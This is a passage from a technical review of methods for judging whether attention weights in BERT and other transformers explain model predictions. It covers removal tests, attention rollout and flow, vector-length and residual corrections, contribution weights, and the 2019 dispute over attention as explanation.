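Attention has lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on every task, and on three tasks it beats a random ranking by less than 0.01. On sufficiency, it beats gradients on four tasks, but by at most 0.015, and it does worse than random on e-SNLI. On the same four tasks, it also matches the passages that people marked as evidence slightly better than gradients do. DeYoung and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

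LIME's lead should be treated with some caution, because both LIME and the test alter the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, picked random sets of words, tested them on BERT and kept the set with the best score. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A method that never tries out removals, such as attention, is at a disadvantage in this kind of test.

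### Unfamiliar sentences and duplicate clues

Removing words can produce text unlike any in the model's training data. The model's output may then change because the text is strange rather than because useful information is missing. Hase and colleagues agree that this is a problem, but not for the usual reason. They argue that, for a given trained model, the cause of the change is clear because the experimenter altered only the words. They worry instead that the model's response to unfamiliar input may depend on arbitrary factors, such as its random initial weights.

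They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves [MASK], which never appeared in that training, so the data gave the model no basis for its answer. If the prediction fell by 0.30, it could have fallen by 0.10 in a copy with a different random start. Each number would correctly describe its own copy's behaviour, but people expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data.

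The objection is weaker for off-the-shelf BERT when only one word is replaced by [MASK], because pre-training included many sentences with several [MASK] tokens. It is stronger for fine-tuned copies. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note that fine-tuning probably makes a model lose its ability to handle [MASK], and that removal tests mask far more of the text than pre-training does, sometimes all of it.

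The result also depends on how the experimenter removes or replaces a word. Deleting "kind" from the example sentence gives "A [MASK] is a of animal", which is ungrammatical. Masking it gives "A [MASK] is a [MASK] of animal", where BERT can easily guess the missing word. Replacing it with "type" changes almost nothing, while replacing it with "enemy" changes how the sentence describes the target. Each of these four changes could give a different estimate of how much BERT relies on "kind".

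Hase and colleagues compared five methods on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture and an improved training procedure. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method:

- blocking attention to them
- replacing them with [MASK]
- deleting them
- setting their vectors to zero
- averaging the model's predictions over words that a language model considered likely in their place

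Removing words by blocking attention to them or replacing them with [MASK] reduced BERT's accuracy least. On a sentiment task, replacing words with zero vectors reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using [MASK]. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Each method removed the same words, so these gaps are due only to how the words were removed.

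Hase and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text is more familiar to the model. This is less convincing for the last method, because likely words can form a natural sentence with a different meaning. Accuracy may then fall because the original label no longer fits.

Duplicate clues cause a separate problem, since each can make the other look unimportant. Madsen and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, the second sentence still shows the reviewer's opinion. This may also explain why, in the priming results, adding a related word has little effect once the rest of the sentence determines the answer.

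### Retraining after removal, and training with gaps

One way to address the unnatural-input objection is to retrain the model on texts with the words already removed. This method, ROAR (remove and retrain), masks the highest-ranked 10% of tokens throughout the data, trains a new model and measures its performance, then repeats this for larger shares. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than it does after masking the same number of tokens at random.

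To deal with duplicate clues, Madsen and colleagues recompute the ranking after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful ranking should put "liked" at the top, and the next round will mask it. They score a ranking by how much faster performance falls than under random masking. A score of 0% means the ranking does no better than random masking, and 100% means performance immediately drops to the level reached with every token masked.

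On eight data sets, attention in an LSTM model scored between 7.6% and 77.7%. It beat plain gradients on all eight, sometimes by very little, but two other gradient methods clearly beat it on film-review sentences from the SST data set. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, and that whether it is depends on the model and the task. Their result contrasts with the low comprehensiveness that DeYoung and colleagues found, but the models and tests differ. Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, but left out its attention because there is no agreed way to turn the weights of many heads into one ranking, so their favourable result provides little evidence about BERT's own heads.

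Retraining has problems of its own. Masking can leak the correct label to the retrained model. For example, if a ranking leads the experimenter to mask "bad" only in negative reviews, any remaining "bad" becomes a sign of a positive one. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a ranking look less faithful than it is. More fundamentally, the retrained model is not the one being explained, and it may learn to use clues that the original ignored.

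In *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021) trained BERT to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with the word itself hidden. It did nearly as well as a BERT trained on the full sentences. When "breed" was hidden in "Google represents a new [MASK] of entrepreneurs" and "The [MASK] of tulip", BERT correctly answered that the meanings differ, while people guessed "type" for both gaps and answered that they were the same. BERT didn't need to see "breed" to answer correctly, but this doesn't prove that a BERT trained on the full sentences ignores it.

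Another approach is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that later removals are familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, accuracy on text with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a similar procedure for RoBERTa on 16 data sets, masking anything from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. They also added a statistical check that the masked test texts are familiar to the model. In their comparison of nine importance measures, those that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients.

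This approach tests the same model that people will use, but only if its developers trained it with gaps. Such training may also change what the model relies on. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, the comprehensiveness of LIME's rankings on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 52 to 36 percentage points when BERT was trained with gaps. They attribute such differences to the altered texts being unlike those that ordinary models were trained on. But a model trained on texts with missing words may also learn to use the remaining words, so removing any particular words would affect it less.

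Some recent tests set each word's vector to zero at random, with a probability that depends on its score, instead of removing the top words completely. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this can favour methods with higher average scores, because they keep more words, even if their rankings are no better. Raw attention weights spread over 20 words average 0.05, so such a test would keep one word on average, while scores averaging 0.5 would keep ten. Huang and Chan correct this by raising the scores to a power that makes every method keep the same expected number of words. On Llama and Mistral, which are decoders, no method was consistently best at finding words that are sufficient by themselves for the model's prediction.

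They also run their test in two ways: the model either computes new attention weights for the altered text or keeps the weights from the original text. When it keeps the original weights, mainly the content passed on from the altered words changes. Comparing the two in BERT would help show how much of a word's effect comes from the content it passes on and how much from its influence on the other words' attention weights.

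## Correcting attention weights for depth and for what each word passes on

Raw attention weights don't reliably show which words BERT used, for two reasons. After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of words, so a weight on a position is a weight on that mixture. At any depth, a large weight on a short value vector passes on very little. Researchers have tried to correct both problems by calculating new scores from the numbers inside the model. Correcting for depth alone has barely helped on BERT, but also correcting for vector length and the residual connections has brought the scores much closer to another measure of importance.

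### How much of a word stays at its own position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in off-the-shelf BERT. For the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ in a given layer, they calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each input word's starting vector $x_i$. They then divided each response by the total over all input words:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

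A position's own word contributed a median of 30.6% of its representation after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The 408 texts came from a collection of paraphrases and averaged about 53 tokens, so an even split would give each token just under 2%. A position's own word therefore still contributes far more than a typical context word, but in the last two layers, another word contributes more than the position's own at 30% of positions. Most of the contribution from context comes from close neighbours.

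A heavily mixed vector can still be traced back to the word it started from. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn BERT's final vectors back into starting vectors, and for 93% of tokens the nearest match in the text was the right word. There is therefore a basis for labelling a position in layer 12 "birds", but a weight on that position can't be read as a weight of the same size on the word.

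### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing weights back to the input words. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer. To allow for the residual connection, which carries a position's own vector forward, Abnar and Zuidema then average the layer's weights $W_l$ with the identity matrix $I$. That matrix gives each position a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everything else:

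$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats each number in $A_l$ as the proportion of information that moves between two positions in that layer. The amount that travels along a path is the product of the proportions on it, and the total from an input word is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives these totals:

$$R = A_L\, A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Here is the calculation for "robins are birds" in a two-layer model, using invented attention weights. Each row of the table lists the weights that one word gives to "robins", "are" and "birds" in layer 1.

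| Word giving the weights | Layer 1 weights | After averaging with the identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| robins | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |
| are | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 |
| birds | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |

Suppose that in layer 2, "robins" gives an attention weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to "are" and 0.2 to "birds". Averaging with the identity matrix changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Information from "birds" can reach "robins" by three paths. It can move there in layer 1 and stay (0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18), go through "are" (0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12), or remain at "birds" until layer 2 (0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07). The total is 0.37. The same calculation for "are" gives 0.06 + 0.165 + 0.02 = 0.245, and the remaining 0.385 comes from "robins" itself.

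In layer 2, the raw attention weight on "are" is three times the weight on "birds", but rollout gives "birds" the higher score. In layer 1, the position of "are" attended mostly to "birds", so part of the layer 2 weight on "are" is indirectly a weight on "birds".

Attention flow uses the same numbers as capacities, so a path can carry only as much as the link with the smallest capacity allows. The score for an input word is the largest total flow that can pass between it and the position under study. With two layers the paths share no links, so the maximum for "birds" is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70, and for "are" it is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.50. In deeper models the paths overlap, and an algorithm has to keep the total flow on every link within its capacity. Flow scores don't sum to 1, because each word's maximum is calculated separately. They also take longer to compute. Abnar and Zuidema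 estimate that doubling the length of the text can multiply the work by 16.

### From a small model to BERT

Abnar and Zuidema ran their main tests on a small model with six layers of eight attention heads each, which they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

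They ranked the tokens by the weight that [CLS] gives them, since the model computes its output from the final vector at [CLS]. They compared this ranking with a ranking by gradients and with a leave-one-out test, in which they replaced each token in turn with a token for unknown words. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Like Kendall's τ, it ranges from −1 to 1.

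| Scores | Leave-one-out, layer 1 | Leave-one-out, layer 3 | Leave-one-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Raw weights do well in layer 1, where each position holds only its own word, and fail in layer 3, as expected if mixing is the problem. The simplest remedy, using only the raw weights from layer 1, would have worked almost as well here as rollout over all six layers.

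The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is odd because rollout changes very little there. It halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS] on itself, so the other tokens keep their relative order and the whole fall must come from [CLS] moving up the ranking. A rank correlation over a short sentence can evidently depend heavily on one token that isn't a word.

The improvement almost disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tested a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 across the 100 sentences.

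"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tried the methods on off-the-shelf BERT with only two sentences, enough to illustrate them but too few to test them. Each sentence had a hidden pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [MASK] book", both rollout and flow agreed with BERT's choice between "his" and "her". In "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", only flow did.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the network, and that they compared their scores with only one rival method, raw attention. The objection about rival methods is fair, but the one about benchmarks depends on the purpose of the test. Human labels would be independent of the network, but they would measure plausibility, and Abnar and Zuidema wanted to measure something closer to faithfulness.

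Researchers still use rollout, sometimes interpreting it more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention could spread information through the layers, and explicitly not as the exact path the model's vectors take.

### Large weights on short vectors

Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so they inherit the second fault. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction for it. After a head has mixed the value vectors, the layer multiplies the result by an output matrix. The order of these steps makes no difference to the result, so one can apply the head's part of that matrix to each value vector first. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector from position $j$, the head contributes

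$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

to position $i$. Kobayashi and colleagues score each position by $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector it adds to this sum. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The next table uses invented vectors of two numbers.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector |
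|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 |
| record | 0.3 | (4, 0) | 4.0 | (1.20, 0.00) | 1.20 |
| type | 0.1 | (−3, 4) | 5.0 | (−0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 |

[SEP] has twice the weight of "record" but adds a vector only a quarter as long. Even "type", with a weight of 0.1, adds a longer vector than [SEP] does.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran off-the-shelf BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. When they took length into account, [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing.

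For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, so the two don't systematically cancel out. Length can still change which word ranks first, because it varies almost independently of weight and, in a typical head, its standard deviation is 22% of its mean.

Rarer words also tend to have longer transformed vectors. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank (1 for the most common word), whereas attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, not by lowering their attention weights. This matters for the ranking test by Nam and colleagues. In "An account is a type of record", the very common words "an", "is", "a" and "of" could outrank "record" by attention weight and still pass on less.

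### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues used algebra to examine the same fault. Suppose the transformed vectors at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2. The rest of the model therefore receives the same output from both sets, although the first gives the middle position the most weight and the second gives it the least.

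Attention weights can generally change without affecting the output when a text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of size $d_v$, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions while staying positive and summing to 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a passage of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions for each position in each head.

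Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights. Its values can be negative and need not sum to 1. On the Wikipedia passages, the peak of attention on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the result from vector lengths. Brunner and colleagues found effective attention identical to raw attention in texts shorter than 64 tokens, which include all the template sentences of the ranking test. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this method either cancels a part of the weights or leaves it unchanged, whereas using vector lengths can shrink a contribution by any amount.

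### A check against human word alignments

Translation allows a test against human labels, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word in a translated sentence. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared these pairs with human alignments. They scored the comparison by alignment error rate, which is 0 for perfect agreement.

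They also had to decide which step of the translation to look at. When the model has just written "a" and is about to write "student", its attention could correspond to either word. The table gives error rates for both choices, averaged over five training runs.

| Scores | Word about to be written, best layer | Word just written, best layer | Word just written, mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
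| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 | 68.5 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 41.4 | 25.0 | 60.4 |

Two established alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Vector lengths gave lower error rates than weights in every column, and in the best layer they also gave a lower error rate than fast_align. The choice between the two readings mattered much more than the choice between weights and lengths. Changing the reading lowered the best layer's error by 17.9 points with weights alone, while switching from weights to lengths lowered it by 4.8 to 6.3 points.

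Choosing the best layer normally requires the human labels. With the better reading, Kobayashi and colleagues could find it without them, because it was the layer whose weighted vectors were longest on average. The same rule gave an error rate of 83.0 with the other reading, so it works only for someone who already knows which reading to use.

Like the ranking test, this one measures only plausibility, and Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on a translation model instead of BERT.

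### Adding the residual connection and layer normalisation

Rollout gives half of each new vector to the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues returned to this assumption a year later, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They split the vector at each position into the part that comes from other tokens and the part that comes from the position itself, and compared the lengths of the two parts:

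$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

They call $r_i$ the context-mixing ratio. Its average in BERT-base depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | Average context-mixing ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 |
| Attention weights, with half for the residual connection | 48.6 |
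| Vector lengths | 85.2 |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3 |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8 |

The true residual share is therefore much larger than one half. The vectors that attention adds are short compared with the vector already at the position, partly because attention gives large weights to short vectors. Layer normalisation, which rescales the sum, reduces attention's share a little further. Attention's small share may help explain why researchers could disable many heads with so little damage.

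In the rollout example, raising the residual connection's share from 50% to 80% lowers the score of "birds" from 0.37 to 0.155 and that of "are" from 0.245 to 0.135. "Birds" still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.125 to 0.02.

BERT draws more on the context at positions where it has to predict a hidden word. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was 19–30% at [MASK], compared with an average of 15–20% over all tokens.

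Different treatments of context may help explain why Kobayashi and colleagues found a ratio of 18.8%, while Brunner and colleagues found that a word accounts for only 30.6% of its own position after one layer. Brunner and colleagues add up the effect of each context word separately, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues first combine the context into one vector, so different contributions can partly cancel. Suppose a position's own vector has length 1 and 50 context words each add a vector of length 0.05 in unrelated directions. Their lengths add up to 2.5, which leaves the word itself with 29% of the total. But the combined context vector has a length of only about 0.35, which leaves the word with 74%. Some of the difference may also arise because Brunner and colleagues measured sensitivity to small changes, using gradients that ran through the feed-forward network too.

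### Combining the corrections across layers

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) then put better numbers for each layer into rollout in *GlobEnc*, using BERT-base models that they had fine-tuned on three tasks. Each BERT layer has two residual connections and two layer normalisations, one pair after attention and one after the feed-forward network, and *GlobEnc* includes all four. Modarressi and colleagues multiplied the layers' scores together and compared the resulting scores for [CLS] with a gradient ranking. The table gives the average Spearman correlation.

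| Scores put into rollout | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference between sentences (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, half for the residual connection | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
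| The same, with the first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row shows rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. On full-sized BERT it barely correlates with the gradient ranking, and on SST-2 the correlation is slightly negative. Vector lengths and the residual connection account for nearly all the improvement.

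Combining layers helps once those corrections are in place. On SST-2, the best single layer reaches 0.41 with GlobEnc's scores, and rollout raises this to 0.78. When the scores include vector lengths but omit the residual connection, rollout raises the result only from 0.41 to 0.44. Rollout therefore depends on a good estimate of what each position keeps.

In the sixth row, including the first layer normalisation makes the calculation more complete, but the correlation collapses. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few entries in each normalisation have extreme learned multipliers, and that those in the first tend to be the opposite of those in the second. They suspect that the two normalisations partly cancel out, so including only one distorts the result.

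Agreement with gradients is also weaker evidence than a removal test. Gradients did worse than LIME in the removal tests by DeYoung and colleagues, so a method could agree with gradients and still miss words that the model relies on. Modarressi and colleagues also ranked words by multiplying each gradient by the word's input vector. This ranking partly measures vector size, as GlobEnc does, which could account for some of the agreement.

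Nam and colleagues suggested that rollout might improve their ranking test. Given these results, plain rollout would be a poor choice for BERT, but a version that uses vector lengths and the measured residual connection would be worth trying. It is unclear whether that version would rank "record" any higher, because none of these correlations involve human labels.

### Direction, and contribution weights

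A vector's length doesn't show its direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other when summed. ALTI, the method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), partly accounts for direction by measuring how far each word's vector is from the output and treating closer vectors as larger contributions. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, object that these distances can't distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from vectors that oppose it, and don't add up to a meaningful total.

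Their alternative measures how much of the output each weighted vector supplies in the output's own direction. With $\tilde v_j$ for the transformed vector from position $j$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the earlier example with [SEP], "record" and "type", the weighted vectors add up to (1.08, 0.64), a vector of length 1.26.

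| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| record | 0.3 | 3.19 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| type | 0.1 | 3.98 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The word "type" ranked above [SEP] by length alone, but it falls to last place when direction is included because its contribution is slightly negative. Contribution weights always sum to 1, but individual weights can be negative or greater than 1.

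Cunningham and Cirone tested four rankings on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. These are all decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For each head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and later ones. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They used the changes in perplexity to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

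Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by vector length helped, dividing by the length of the output helped slightly more, and including direction brought the largest improvement. On tasks such as multiple-choice questions, using contribution weights to select which tokens to drop also let LLaMA keep its accuracy at higher rates of removal.

Two features of the test favour this outcome. Setting a vector to zero does nothing if it was already close to zero, so a ranking that includes length has an advantage over one that doesn't. Cunningham and Cirone also exempted attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a great deal of weight whatever the text says. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token gets 70.8% of the attention on average but makes only 14.2% of the contribution. (The figures for LLaMA-3B are identical to the last digit, so one set may be a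 copying error.)

When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. They interpret this as attention weights wrongly ranking sinks as the most important tokens. In their main test, however, the best ranking is the one whose top tokens do the most damage when removed. The models plainly do rely on sinks, though not for their meaning. The result in favour of contribution weights therefore holds for tokens that carry content. That is the relevant comparison for context words, but it does not cover everything a model depends on.

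A short value vector can still matter. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's already short value vector in LLaMA, perplexity rose steadily. The vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, and they argue that it cancels the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights. If [SEP] plays a similar part in BERT, its small contribution wouldn't prove that it does nothing. But Clark and colleagues found that small changes to the weights on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions, which suggests that it does little. Cunningham and Cirone say their measure should in principle apply to encoders, but they didn't test it on BERT.

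Contribution weights also don't account for mixing across layers. The test removed positions inside each layer, so scoring the words themselves would still require combining the layers.

### The feed-forward network and other omissions

Most of these methods leave out the feed-forward network, which can strengthen or erase what attention has brought to a position. The network's output can't be divided among the words that went into it. For example, a function might keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. If one word supplies 3 and another −2, the function receives their sum, 1, and returns 1. Applied to each word separately, it returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3. GlobEnc therefore skips the network and includes only the residual connection around it.

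*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the analysis of vector lengths to feed-forward networks and reports that they change how much each word contributes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) instead intervenes on the model with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and compares the layer's output with the original. The comparison comes after the feed-forward network, so it covers the whole layer without splitting it into parts. According to *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), this is the main reason Value Zeroing gives more reliable results than the alternatives.

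The formulas for rollout, vector lengths and contribution weights also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they leave out a context word's influence on how much weight other words receive. If replacing "type" with "enemy" made [MASK] attend less to "record", the prediction could change a great deal because the vector from "record" would contribute less, but all three scores would attribute that effect to "record" alone.

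A complete breakdown of the vector at [MASK] would still not fully explain the prediction. BERT has to turn that vector into a probability for "account", and a word may supply a large part of the vector without affecting that probability. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, carry a separate vector for each input word through all the layers and then convert these vectors into effects on the model's prediction. They report that DecompX consistently beats earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness. The attention weights that people draw as lines between words are only one part of this calculation, and the scores improve as the other parts are included.

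## Changing the attention weights and the dispute over attention as explanation

An experimenter can also change the attention weights and see whether the model's output changes. If the output hardly changes, it is difficult to claim that the original weights show why the model gave it. Three groups ran such tests on small text classifiers in 2019. They all found cases where large changes to the weights made little difference to the prediction, but they disagreed about whether this rules out attention as an explanation. Later work on transformers mostly suggests that the weights alone are a poor guide to what the output depends on, although little of it changed the weights of BERT itself.

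### Shuffled and substituted weights

The typical classifier in this dispute has a single attention layer on top of an LSTM. The LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the classifier predicts a label from the weighted sum. Each word therefore has only one attention weight, whereas in BERT it has many.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first ranked the words of each text by attention. They used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with a leave-one-out ranking and with a gradient-based ranking computed with the attention weights held fixed. They also tested a context-free classifier, in which each vector depends only on its own word. The table shows average correlations for six of their tasks, with a range where the average differed between labels.

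| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Context-free, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
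| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking means nothing, and this noise could lower the correlations. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on every task except SNLI those two methods agreed better with each other than with attention. Their reply isn't decisive, because both methods measure the effect of changing a word at the input, while attention acts later. The context-free classifier gives a better reason to doubt that noise is the cause, since its attention matched the gradients much more closely on the same texts. Jain and Wallace accept that the rankings might still agree on the few most important words.

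They then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. In many texts this hardly changed the output, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In a negative film review, for example, the classifier gave a high weight to "waste" and its output was 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

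$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln\frac{\beta_j}{m_j} \qquad\qquad m_j = \frac{\alpha_j+\beta_j}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a picture that highlights "waste" is misleading.

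The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. A classifier judges "a wonderful film" by multiplying the score at each position by its attention weight, adding the results, and converting the total into a probability that the text is positive.

| Classifier | Scores at "a", "wonderful", "film" | Probability with weights 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | Probability with weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
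|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | 0, 4, 0 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| With an LSTM | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The two sets of weights have a divergence of 0.46. Swapping them ruins the context-free prediction but barely affects the LSTM classifier's, because the LSTM has already copied information about "wonderful" to its neighbours. The classifier therefore still relies on "wonderful" when most of the weight is on "a". A stable output shows that a weight on a position can't be read as a weight on the word there, not that the highlighted word was unimportant. Jain and Wallace also suspect this kind of mixing.

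In one clear exception, changing the weights did change the classifier's prediction when it had detected diabetes. They suggest that a few words in those notes are such reliable signs of the disease that the prediction fails without them.

### Setting the largest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention identifies the vectors that matter to the classifier's final layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

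The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. In the main version, one attention layer combined words into sentences and another combined sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith changed only the weights on sentences.

Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the largest weight and removing a random one. In 7.6–12.2% of texts, depending on the data set, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted label but removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in roughly 1–3% of texts. Large weights are therefore informative. But in 84–90% of texts, neither removal changed the label, although the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. They think this is partly because several sentences can each reveal the answer.

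Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items in ranked order until the model's label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients, which here measure how sensitive the decision is to each attention weight, did better. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. They claim only that smaller sets of items than those attention finds can change the label, not that gradients give the true order of importance.

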